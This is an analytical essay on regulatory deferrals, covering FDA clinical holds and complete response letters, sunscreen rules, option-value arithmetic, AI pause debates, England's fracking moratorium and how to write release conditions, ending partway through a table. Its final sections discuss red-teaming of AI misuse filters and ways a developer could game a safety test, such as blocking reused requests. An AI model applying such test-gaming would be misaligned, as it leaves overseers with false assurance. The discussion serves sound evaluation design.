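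The European Medicines Agency stops its review clock while a company answers questions, which makes it easier to see who is responsible for a delay. *Impact of regulatory measures on the approval timelines* found that for advanced therapies, such as gene and cell treatments, the clock was stopped for a median of 164 days, with a range of 26 to 1,351. Products in PRIME, a scheme that gives promising medicines early support, had a median first stop of 58 days, compared with 169 for other products. Early advice may have helped those companies prepare, or the scheme may have selected companies and products that were already stronger.

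### How often a deferral ends in permission

Most new trials go ahead without a hold. In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial investigational new drug applications (INDs) and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold in the first 30 days. More than half of those 125 became active within a year. The most common reasons for a hold were problems with chemistry and manufacturing, which a sponsor can often fix without a new trial.

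The FDA's drug centre had 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, of which 121 were partial, up from 234 in 2018 and 198 in 2012, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. These totals are not comparable with the 125 for 2013, which covers only initial applications in their first month. They also do not show whether the FDA has become stricter or has more trials to oversee.

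Researchers know less about how long holds last, because the FDA does not routinely publish holds and only listed companies have to disclose them to investors. *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) found 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021. Holds over toxicity took a median of 74 days to resolve, and those over manufacturing took 108. A poster described in CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) covered 94 holds on all kinds of product from January 2020 to January 2024 and gave an average of 6.2 months. A few very long holds raise an average more than a median, which may explain part of the gap. The drug centre alone had 380 holds in one year, so both samples are a small share of the total and none of these figures should be taken as typical.

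Snyder and colleagues also measured how a toxicity hold affected the sponsor's market value. Large drug companies lost nothing, but small and medium-sized biotechnology companies lost a median of 15%, so a small company is unlikely to neglect a hold.

The best evidence on complete responses comes from Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*. They reviewed every application for a new molecular entity (an active ingredient never before sold in the United States) that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012, except those for diagnostic products and those withdrawn before the FDA acted. They used public documents and internal FDA correspondence to find out why applications failed.

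Of the 302 applications, the FDA approved 151 in the first round. Companies resubmitted 87 of the other 151 at least once, and the FDA had approved 71 of those by June 2013. These approvals came a median of 435 days after the first unfavourable letter, with a range of 47 days to about six and a half years. Of the 80 applications still not approved, companies had not resubmitted 64. The cut-off date makes the final approval rate look a little low, because companies that first applied in 2012 had less than a year to try again.

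The FDA's goal for a substantial resubmission is six months, so companies probably spent much of the median delay fixing their applications. Efficacy problems, meaning that the company had not shown the drug to work well enough, affected 39% of the drugs that won approval late and 76% of those that never did. A list of defects helps a company that lacks information or has a poor factory, but it cannot do much for a drug that does not work. Safety problems were about equally common in the two groups (52% and 54%), although none of the 11 drugs whose trials showed numerically more deaths than the comparison treatment won approval during the study.

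First-round approvals seem to have become more common. Sacks and colleagues found rates of 68% for priority applications and 40% for standard ones. The FDA's preliminary figures for applications filed in fiscal year 2024 are 76% for priority and 68% for standard. Sacks and colleagues left out biologics, so the two counts may not cover the same mix of products.

The procedure can also repeat several times. In a programme to register HIV drugs for poorer countries, 95 of 260 applications received at least one complete response letter, 20 received at least three and one received six, according to *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program*. Manufacturing and chemistry accounted for the largest share of the reasons. The FDA sets no limit on the number of rounds. Each letter is a new decision with its own reasons, which keeps the process from drifting, but patients may still wait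 a long time for a medicine they need.

### Publishing the letters

For decades the FDA treated complete response letters as confidential, and companies could describe them as they liked. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Those letters were for products the agency had since approved, so they were more useful for learning how companies fix defects than why some never do. The FDA later began releasing letters soon after sending them.

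The FDA has also deferred publishing these letters. It paused publication in April 2026 after a law firm filed a petition for an unnamed manufacturer, confirmed the pause in July, and resumed a few days later. In November it appeared to have paused again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). The dispute is partly legal. Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert*, argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own rules, and the former commissioner Marty Makary asked Congress for explicit authority to publish them before he left in May. The dispute is also practical, because someone has to remove trade secrets from each letter. The petition asked the FDA to notify companies before publication, which would let them contest what it leaves in.

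The letters are useful to people other than the applicant. In *Watchdog Wednesday*, Hobbs (2026) drew lessons for other companies from the refusals that Summit Therapeutics and Capricor Therapeutics received in November 2026, and found that the FDA's warnings and the ways forward it offers are usually easy to see. If the letters aren't published, each company may have to learn of a common defect from its own refusal, and patients and investors hear only the company's account.

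### Approvals just before a deadline

A review deadline might make officials careless. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008). They found that after the user fee law took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Because few drugs are withdrawn, the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

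FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they found no statistically significant link after correcting the errors. Carpenter and his co-authors re-ran their analysis and stood by the main conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and another group of colleagues published a larger study in the *American Journal of Political Science*. It again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems, and suggested that this happens because deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review.

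A more innocent explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may reach the deadline more often and also turn out to be more dangerous. This cannot easily explain the whole pattern, because the comparison drugs included some that the FDA approved after a missed deadline, and those should have been at least as difficult. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, reports that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved in those periods have more reported harms. Holidays have no obvious connection with how difficult a drug is to assess, so haste is a plausible cause, though neither study could assign drugs to dates at random.

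Even if deadlines cause some harm, slower review may cause more. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the quicker reviews under the first two fee agreements were worth well over 100,000 life-years to patients. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons could have caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. The gain is an economic benefit converted into life-years, so it depends on the monetary value placed on a year of life. It is still an attempt to estimate *D*, the harm of delay.

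The evidence justifies some precautions, but not abandoning deadlines. A regulator can set earlier internal dates for the hard questions and avoid having many decisions due at once. It can also give staff who don't have enough evidence on the last day a respectable alternative to approval, such as the complete response letter.

The FDA has recently tested much shorter reviews through a pilot, begun under Commissioner Makary, that gave selected products vouchers for a decision in one or two months. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the agency has issued no new vouchers since May 2026, although the health department says the pilot continues.

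### Sunscreen, where the deadlines produced more deferrals

The United States regulates sunscreens as drugs, while the European Union regulates them as cosmetics. By 2014 companies had applications pending for eight sunscreen ingredients already sold abroad, and some of the applications dated from the early 2000s. Congress responded with the Sunscreen Innovation Act, which set deadlines for the FDA to decide.

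The FDA answered on time, telling the companies behind all eight ingredients by the end of February 2015 that it did not have enough data to find them safe and effective. It asked, among other things, for trials measuring how much of each ingredient passes through the skin into the blood. In 2017 the GAO found that all eight applications were still waiting for more data and that companies doubted whether producing it was worth the money.

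The FDA had a reasonable case. People spread sunscreen over much of their bodies for decades, starting in childhood, and long use abroad is weak evidence about slow harms that nobody has looked for. In trials published in 2019 and 2020, FDA researchers found that several ingredients already on the American market entered the blood at levels above the threshold at which the agency wants further safety tests. But critics could point out that sunscreen helps prevent skin cancer, and that some of the foreign ingredients block long-wave ultraviolet light better than American products do.

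The deadlines in the 2014 law failed mainly because they bound only the FDA, which could not produce the evidence. The companies could, but they had no deadline to produce it or withdraw, and no strong reason to pay for it. Once the FDA accepted an ingredient, competitors could use it too, so the company that had paid for the tests would have had to share the benefit. The sponsor of an ordinary drug application, by contrast, can expect a patent or a period of exclusive sales.

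In 2020 Congress replaced the old procedure with a faster one that includes user fees and gives a company 18 months of exclusive sales if it wins approval for a new ingredient. The Swiss-Dutch company DSM-Firmenich then pursued one of the original eight, bemotrizinol. In December 2025 the FDA proposed to allow it in concentrations of up to 6%, for adults and for children from six months of age. The proposal can take effect only through a final order, after public comment. It was still the first favourable ruling on any of the eight, eleven years after the 2014 law. The new rewards may not fully explain this, since other things changed too, but the company did produce the evidence once it had something to gain from it.

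### What carries over to AI

A list of defects is the easiest part of the drug procedure to copy. Suppose a health ministry defers a chatbot that advises patients on their symptoms. The ministry could list two defects that block release: the chatbot missed too many descriptions of a heart attack, and nobody had tested it in the country's second language. A complaint about the length of its answers would go in a separate list, which the developer would not have to address before release. Amazon's moratorium on Rekognition contained no list of blocking defects.

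The ministry should also set a deadline for each side, as drug regulators do. The developer might have six months to send a complete reply, and the ministry might have 30 days to answer it. A year is too long for many AI products, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. The ministry should say who judges whether a reply is complete, and it could let the developer appeal that judgement, which would close the gap in the FDA's deadlines.

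When the developer stops replying, the ministry should close the file after a warning and leave the developer free to apply again. Drug regulators can choose whether to take this step, but an AI regulator would do better to make it automatic. Abandoned applications would then not look like live ones, and everyone else would know that no decision is coming. The drug applicant's right to demand a formal refusal is also worth copying, because it lets the party harmed by indefinite delay end it.

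Other parts of drug regulation depend on conditions that don't hold for AI. The FDA can keep a new drug off the entire American market, which gives a company its reason to answer a complete response letter. A developer refused by one ministry can usually sell the same model to other customers or publish it for anyone to download. A ministry can hold back only the uses it controls, such as purchases by public hospitals, and it will rarely have nearly as much money or staff as the FDA.

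Drugs also stay the same while the regulator waits. After the median delay of 435 days, a resubmitted pill contains the same molecule, and most of the earlier evidence still applies. In the same time, an AI developer may have changed the model, its instructions or the tools it can use, and any of these changes could fix an old defect or create a new one. Medical device regulators address part of this problem by agreeing in advance which changes a developer may make. For other systems, the ruling has to identify the version it covers, and the ministry has to decide how much testing to repeat when the system changes.

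Drug regulators also have long experience with what to measure, such as survival or the number of heart attacks, though they still disagree with companies about it. Sacks and colleagues attributed 20 of the 151 first-round failures to unsatisfactory endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures) and found uncertainty about the dose in 24. Many uses of AI have no accepted endpoint, and a good score on a test may not predict how a system behaves with real users.

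Drug sponsors can reduce this risk by meeting the FDA before their largest trials to agree on the design. Officials record the agreement in minutes and must presume that a study which follows it has an adequate objective and design for approval, unless an important scientific development intervenes. An AI developer would want the same protection before paying for a long evaluation. The ministry would have to decide what result it needs before it sees the data, and could not ask for a different study later just because it disliked the result.

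## Deciding whether to wait, and for how long

A health ministry can write a good list of its symptom chatbot's defects and still be wrong to hold the chatbot back. Patients go without the chatbot while the ministry waits, so waiting is worthwhile only if the ministry learns something that could change its decision. Economists worked out this argument in the 1970s for the development of wild land. The ministry can also use it to estimate roughly how long a deferral should last.

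### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that cannot be restored after development. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out a simple version of the problem. A planner can develop a tract of land now, or preserve it and decide again in a second period. Developing now settles the land's use for both periods. The planner will learn which use is worth more in the second period only when that period begins.

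Let *A* be the land's value in the second period if someone develops it, and *B* its value if nobody does. A planner who ignores the coming information picks the use with the higher expected value (E), which gives max(E[*A*], E[*B*]). A planner who waits can pick the better use after learning both values, which gives an expected value of E[max(*A*, *B*)]. The second figure is never smaller than the first. Economists call the difference the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action.

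In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the corresponding argument about business investment. A firm can build a factory now, at a cost it will never recover, or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. The firm is like an investor with a call option, who may buy a share at a fixed price but does not have to. Fisher points out that the option to postpone is valuable only because the firm learns by waiting.

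Deferring an AI system makes sense only when the outcome is uncertain, the release is hard to undo, and the agency has a way to learn during the wait. Amazon had plenty of doubt about police use of Rekognition, but it gave nobody the job of reducing it. Some releases are much harder to undo than others. A ministry can switch off a chatbot in an afternoon, though it cannot undo the harm to a patient who took its bad advice. A developer cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

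### A worked example

Suppose an AI system would benefit the public by 10 units a month for 24 months, after which something newer will replace it. There is a 5% chance that it has a serious flaw, which would cost *L* units if the agency released the system. Releasing now is worth:

24 × 10 − 0.05 × *L* = 240 − 0.05*L*

The agency could instead hold the system for three months while testers study it. If there is a flaw, the testers find it 80% of the time, and the agency then drops the system for good. They never report a flaw that isn't there. The chance that they find one is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, and in that case the system yields nothing. In the other 96% of cases the agency releases it with 21 months left, which are worth 210 units. A 1% chance remains that the system is flawed and the testers missed it. Waiting is therefore worth:

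0.96 × 210 − 0.01 × *L* = 201.6 − 0.01*L*

By waiting, the agency gives up 38.4 units of benefit and avoids an expected loss of 0.04*L*. The two choices are equally good when *L* is 960.

| Cost of a flaw (*L*) | Release now | Study for three months | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 215 | 196.6 | Release now |
| 960 | 192 | 192 | Either |
| 2,000 | 140 | 181.6 | Study |
| 6,000 | −60 | 141.6 | Study |
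| 25,000 | −1,010 | −48.4 | Refuse |

If *L* is below 210, the study cannot change the decision, because even a system with a known flaw would do more good than harm over its remaining 21 months. Above 4,800, releasing the system immediately is worse than never releasing it, so the agency could justify permitting it only after it passes the study. Above 20,160, the agency should refuse the system even if it passes, because the 1% chance of a missed flaw outweighs the expected benefit.

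When *L* is 2,000, an agency that waited three months and learned nothing would end up with 210 − 100, or 110 units. The study raises that to 181.6, so the information is worth 71.6. Waiting itself loses 30 units, which leaves a net gain of 41.6 over immediate release. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two versions of option value that Fisher treated as equivalent. The environmental version is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, and the business version is the net value of waiting. An agency that has yet to decide needs the net figure, 41.6.

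Each further month without new learning reduces that gain by 9.6 units, which is 10 units times the 96% chance that the agency will release the system, so the full 41.6 units are gone after another 4.3 months. If the deferral lasts longer than about 7.3 months in all, the agency would have done better to release the system on the first day.

An agency still deferring in the eighth month should release a system that passed its study, since every extra month loses another 9.6 units. The break-even figure is more useful at the start. If the agency doubts that it can turn a three-month study into a decision within seven months, it should not defer. This limit allows the deferral to take about 2.4 times as long as planned, but all three American pauses on gain-of-function research took more than three times as long as planned.

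The same arithmetic can be used to decide when to stop studying. Suppose a second three-month study would find 80% of the flaws that the first one missed. With *L* at 2,000, it would lower the expected value from 181.6 to about 167.4, because it removes less risk than the first study and takes about as long. A second study is worthwhile only when *L* is above 3,780.

The agency does not need exact figures to use this method. With *L* at 2,000 and everything else unchanged, waiting is better whenever the chance of a flaw is above roughly 2.1%. If that chance is 5%, the study has to catch only about a third of flaws to justify a three-month wait. An official can therefore decide without knowing whether the chance is 4% or 8%, but needs some idea of whether the study would catch flaws.

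### What the example leaves out

The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses, but a company deciding for itself may bear only some of them. Suppose it receives all the benefit but bears only a tenth of the loss. When *L* is 2,000, the company loses only 200, so it would profit from releasing the system even after the testers had found the flaw. *Options, Quasi-Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource of Environmental Value* reports the same tendency in environmental economics, where private decision-makers invest more than is best for society. Officials can be biased toward waiting, since people seldom blame them for the harm of delay.

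The example also assumes that the agency must drop a flawed system. If the developer could repair it in two months, the system would still have 19 useful months, and the agency would prefer to wait whenever *L* was above 770 instead of 960. Being able to reverse a release weakens the case for waiting. An agency that can withdraw the system within hours might learn more from a trial with a few hundred patients than from a laboratory study, and would lose less time.

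Rivals can make waiting more or less worthwhile. If another supplier releases a system with the same flaw during the three months, the public may suffer much of the harm anyway, but the agency may learn about the flaw from that supplier's customers without paying for a study.

Catastrophic losses are the hardest to account for. A 1% chance of losing 20,000 units has the same expected value as a certain loss of 200, but a government may reasonably accept a larger certain loss to avoid the risk of ruin. Nobody has good estimates of the probability or size of an AI catastrophe, and a large enough one would leave no later period in which to use what people had learned.

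### Whether pausing AI gains useful time

A company or country that stops developing its most capable models might let a rival take the lead in AI, which is why the dispute over pausing AI development is mostly about rivals and catastrophes. A ministry that delays deploying one chatbot does not run that risk.

The case for a pause is that safety research needs time to catch up. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement in which the AI company Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow or ..." the most advanced development. That time would be used for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and for helping society adapt. Anthropic also promised to work on ways for developers to check that their rivals had stopped.

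The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, not just have the option to. Writing for the group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown probably requires an international agreement. One purpose of the pause would be to show China that America was serious before negotiating. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

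Lifland was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Both accept that a rival could overtake a country that stops alone, but Amodei concludes that the country should keep going, while Lifland thinks it should seek a deal. They also disagree about how much time the safety work needs. Short delays may gain very little time. Lifland's group put the gain from Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run at a median of two to three days.

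Earlier critics worried about badly designed pauses. *We're not ready*, an essay from 2023, accepted that the world was unprepared for dangerous models but warned that campaigning for a pause might produce only a partial one, in which some countries stopped and others did not. *AI pause will likely backfire*, from the same year, argued that a pause could make later progress more sudden, leaving researchers less time to evaluate and correct each new system before the next one arrived.

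Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026) that a country that stops AI development may have to restart from a worse position. He thinks development has so far gone unusually well in three respects: progress depends on huge data centres that governments can track, several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He expects that after a pause, investors and engineers would start again elsewhere, perhaps under a government less open to democratic pressure.

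In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Leicht doubts that it will pass, but if something like it did, he expects a coalition worried mainly about jobs and large technology companies to accept the quick domestic victory and put off seeking an enforceable treaty. He thinks a pause without such a treaty would be worse than no pause, even for people who care only about catastrophic risk. He would start with transparency rules and independent audits, then add narrow regulations for the problems they reveal.

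*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* answers Leicht point by point. It argues that a pause is meant to provide time to improve the situation, so it is a mistake to treat it as swapping the current situation for a random new one. It also argues that having several leading companies may be bad because it makes them race, and that it matters little who wins if the race probably ends in human extinction. It predicts that US national security officials would resist a pause that bound only the US, and raises the question of what advocates of audits would do if the audits showed that only a global pause was safe enough.

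In a comment on the reply, Leicht conceded that his article had not properly explained why a pause would work like a new draw. He explained that he doubted AI companies' finances could survive a pause, because those finances depend on continued building. He argued that others would keep pursuing advanced AI because they had seen it was possible, and might choose methods that were harder to monitor. He also doubted that security officials would be strong enough to delay a popular pause for years of negotiation but not strong enough to stop it.

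Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger. People who expect the present leaders to build safe AI have much more to lose if a careless rival overtakes them than people who expect the leaders to fail too, so the latter have more reason to accept the risk of a badly designed pause. Leicht's objection is strongest against an open-ended national moratorium, because companies and investors would have time to reorganise around it. It is much weaker against a short delay by a developer whose lead is longer than the delay. Leicht's opponents still have to show that researchers would learn enough in the time gained, and *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* does not specify what researchers would need to find out.

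Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still thinks it would be a blunder to halt development and then resume in a worse position, but he wants governments to be able to choose how fast AI develops. They could limit the computing power used for development, require developers to meet safety standards before going further, or cap how much progress developers make at a time. He thinks politicians will soon want to slow AI anyway, and that without a prepared method they may simply shut down one or two laboratories.

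### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long to wait, counting only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence, if it went well, could extend this to about 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and the chance that AI kills everyone is *x*, launching gives people longer expected lives whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

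These limits do not show that anyone should launch at 97%, because waiting might make the launch safer. Bostrom therefore adds a timing model in which safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people continue to die of ordinary causes. The best launch time is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

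| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The first row matches Arrow and Fisher's point that there is no reason to wait if waiting does not improve anything. Very fast progress also shortens the delay, because researchers soon finish the useful work.

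But the results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a 50% risk of extinction that research cannot reduce, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice becomes never to launch. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, it is again to launch at once. A government could not base a decision of this size on a model whose answer reverses with such modest changes.

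*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, which may matter even more. In a note above the forum version, Bostrom says that a full judgement would have to include factors he does not cover. He also cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays can be best if everyone who might ever live counts and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

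Bostrom's advice on when to pause depends less on these figures. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. Progress would slow once they had solved the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Pausing too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help.

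Bostrom then adds safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. These tests can separate a terrible system from a tolerable one, but cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even so, the best approach becomes launching sooner if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a launch date in advance. For a smaller deployment, this means tying release to evidence, although he notes that the tests are useful only if the decision-maker is willing to act on the results.

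Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. This needs no new regulator, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, shorter than the optimal pause in many of his models. Governments could make a pause last longer, but they would risk it never ending.

Bostrom compares that risk to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but finds the water too cold. On each launch date, people say "not today". Repeated delay can also happen without any weakness of will, if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer, for their own sake, to wait a few more decades. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A regulator that controls all access to a market is in much the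 same position, because no competitor will end the wait.

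## Writing the conditions for release

When no competitor will end a regulator's wait, the release conditions must end it. A good condition lets the regulator, the applicant and an outsider agree on whether a given result is enough. England's moratorium on fracking had no such condition, and in 2022 two governments reached opposite decisions from the same scientific report within five weeks.

### "Compelling new evidence"

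Fracking means pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to crack it and release gas. In 2019 the company Cuadrilla was fracking for shale gas in Lancashire when monitors recorded more than 120 tremors, most too small to feel, according to the BBC's *Fracking ban lifted, government announces*. After a magnitude 2.9 tremor that August, nearly 200 people reported damage to their homes, according to *Significant knowledge gaps makes forecasting fracking earthquakes a scientific challenge* (2022) on Drill or Drop, a news site that covers onshore drilling.

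In November 2019 UK ministers announced a moratorium on fracking "until compelling new evidence is provided" (*Government ends support for fracking*). The ministerial statement added that the evidence had to address the prediction and management of tremors (Parallel Parliament, 2019). The sentence that set the condition did not specify how accurate a prediction had to be or who would decide whether the evidence was compelling.

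In April 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, asked the British Geological Survey to report within three months on what scientists had learned. His *Shale fracturing review letter to BGS* (2022) conceded that the reasons for the pause "have not gone away". Drill or Drop (2022) noted that the Survey would use existing research, without any drilling or seismic monitoring. The Survey submitted its report on 5 July, according to its *Scientific report published* (2022), and concluded that forecasting large earthquakes "remains a scientific challenge".

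The government published that report on 22 September and lifted the moratorium the same day. Gas prices were at a record high, and Liz Truss's new government wanted more domestic energy, according to S&P Global's *UK lifts moratorium on shale gas fracking* (2022). In a Commons speech reproduced in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*, the opposition complained that ministers could not supply the evidence and were changing the safety limits instead.

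Five weeks later, under the next prime minister, Grant Shapps restored the moratorium with the same condition. His *2022 Statement on Shale Gas Exploration* cited the Survey's report as a reason. It also repeated an election promise not to support shale gas extraction unless the science showed "categorically" that it was safe, a stricter standard than compelling evidence. The gas company IGas hinted at legal action, according to Drill or Drop's *IGas hints at legal action as government issues new WMS* (2022).

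Ministers in 2019 should have said who would judge whether the condition had been met, even if they did not know what kind of evidence might turn up. They could also have set a number and let someone revise it, since their first choice might be wrong. For example, they could have written that the regulator would consider applications again once a forecasting method had predicted the largest tremor to within half a magnitude in nine out of ten past operations whose results its developers had not seen. Those figures are invented, and experts would have to choose the real ones. With a condition like this, gas companies could have paid for a study using records from abroad, though critics might fairly have doubted that foreign rock behaves like Lancashire's.

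### What a condition needs

A release condition should concern something people can observe, such as the size of a tremor or the number of heart attacks a chatbot misses. It needs a threshold that most results fall clearly above or below, and a named judge for the rest. Someone bound by the ruling must also be able to meet the condition, and California's condition for new nuclear plants fails this requirement.

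Even a precise threshold can measure the wrong thing. England's fracking moratorium covers only operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in a single stage, or 10,000 in total. By September 2026 companies were seeking to frack below those volumes at three sites, according to Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026). The energy minister, Martin McCluskey, told Parliament that such work did not have the same safety problems. Claire Young, an opposition MP, called the limit "an arbitrary measure of fluid used" and wanted the law to define fracking by its purpose and effects. This limit determines what the moratorium covers, not when it ends, but a release threshold can have the same flaw. It should measure something as close as possible to the harm that people fear, which in Lancashire was ground shaking.

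After issuing its ruling, the decision-maker should add conditions only if it can cite evidence it did not have at the time. Having become more nervous is not enough. The International Whaling Commission could probably have justified its extra demand for inspectors under this rule, because it had since learned that Soviet catch records were false.

The ruling should also state what result would mean refusal. Otherwise a product that fails its tests stays on hold. Under England's moratorium, no finding would have led to a permanent refusal, and officials were unsure what to do with Cuadrilla's wells in the meantime. The regulator ordered the company to plug and abandon them by June 2022, then lifted the order and gave it another year to propose a credible new use, as Drill or Drop reported. McCluskey now says a new energy bill will stop the government from issuing shale gas licences, which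 would amount to a refusal.

AI companies also find it hard to specify what would make them refuse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A reader cannot tell from that promise which finding would convince the company.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a company holds back a chatbot "until the misuse filters are good enough". A misuse filter is software that blocks requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. This condition is invented, but real ones can be just as loose. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model by at least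 six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei could extend that delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That condition sets a date, but it lets the company judge its own progress and gives no threshold for how much is enough.

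To turn "good enough" into a number, the company has to know how much a clean test result proves. Let *p* be the share of dangerous requests that get past the filter. The chance that the filter blocks all *n* requests in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

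Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A test of 300 requests with no failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 requests with no failures. Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how many people will try and how much harm one success could do. At that rate, if users make 10,000 such requests a year, about ten will get through.

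A rule that allows no failures often rejects good filters. A filter that lets through only 0.5% of requests, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of getting through 300 requests without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures gives the same protection and is fairer to the developer.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 300 requests, no failures | Chance of passing: 630 requests, at most two failures |
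|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble what the filter will face in use. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to a single test than to 300. If one attacker finds a trick that works on almost any request, others can copy it, and the failure rate measured before release is no longer a good guide to the failure rate in use. The company therefore also needs skilled people to search for such tricks. If they find none, that is useful evidence, but the 3/*n* rule does not apply to it, because the hours they spend searching are not independent tests.

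### Repeated attempts

A developer whose system fails can try again, so an unsafe system may eventually pass by luck. If it has a 10% chance of passing each attempt, its chance of passing at least once is 41% in five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵) and 19% in two.

Those calculations assume that the testers use fresh requests each time. If they reuse the old ones, the developer can block those requests and pass the next test with a filter that is otherwise no better. The developer could also build several versions of the filter, run its own copy of the test on each and submit the one that scores best. So the testers should keep the requests secret and count every submission.

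Limiting attempts has a drawback, because a developer that has repaired its filter deserves another attempt. Most of the resubmitted drug applications that Sacks and colleagues counted eventually won approval, and many of those companies had presumably fixed a real problem. The ruling can require the developer to explain what it changed before each new attempt. It can also make each attempt harder to pass by luck. To keep the total risk at 5% over five attempts, an unsafe system must have only about a 1% chance of passing each time, which takes roughly 460 clean tests per attempt instead of 300.

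### The filter condition rewritten

With these figures the company can replace "until the misuse filters are good enough" with something an outsider could apply.

| Part of the condition | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the filter let through 1% or more of serious requests for help with a biological weapon? |
| Test | An outside laboratory named in the ruling writes 800 new requests and keeps them secret from the company |
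| Search for tricks | Five experienced attackers, paid for success, spend 100 hours each looking for a method that works on most requests |
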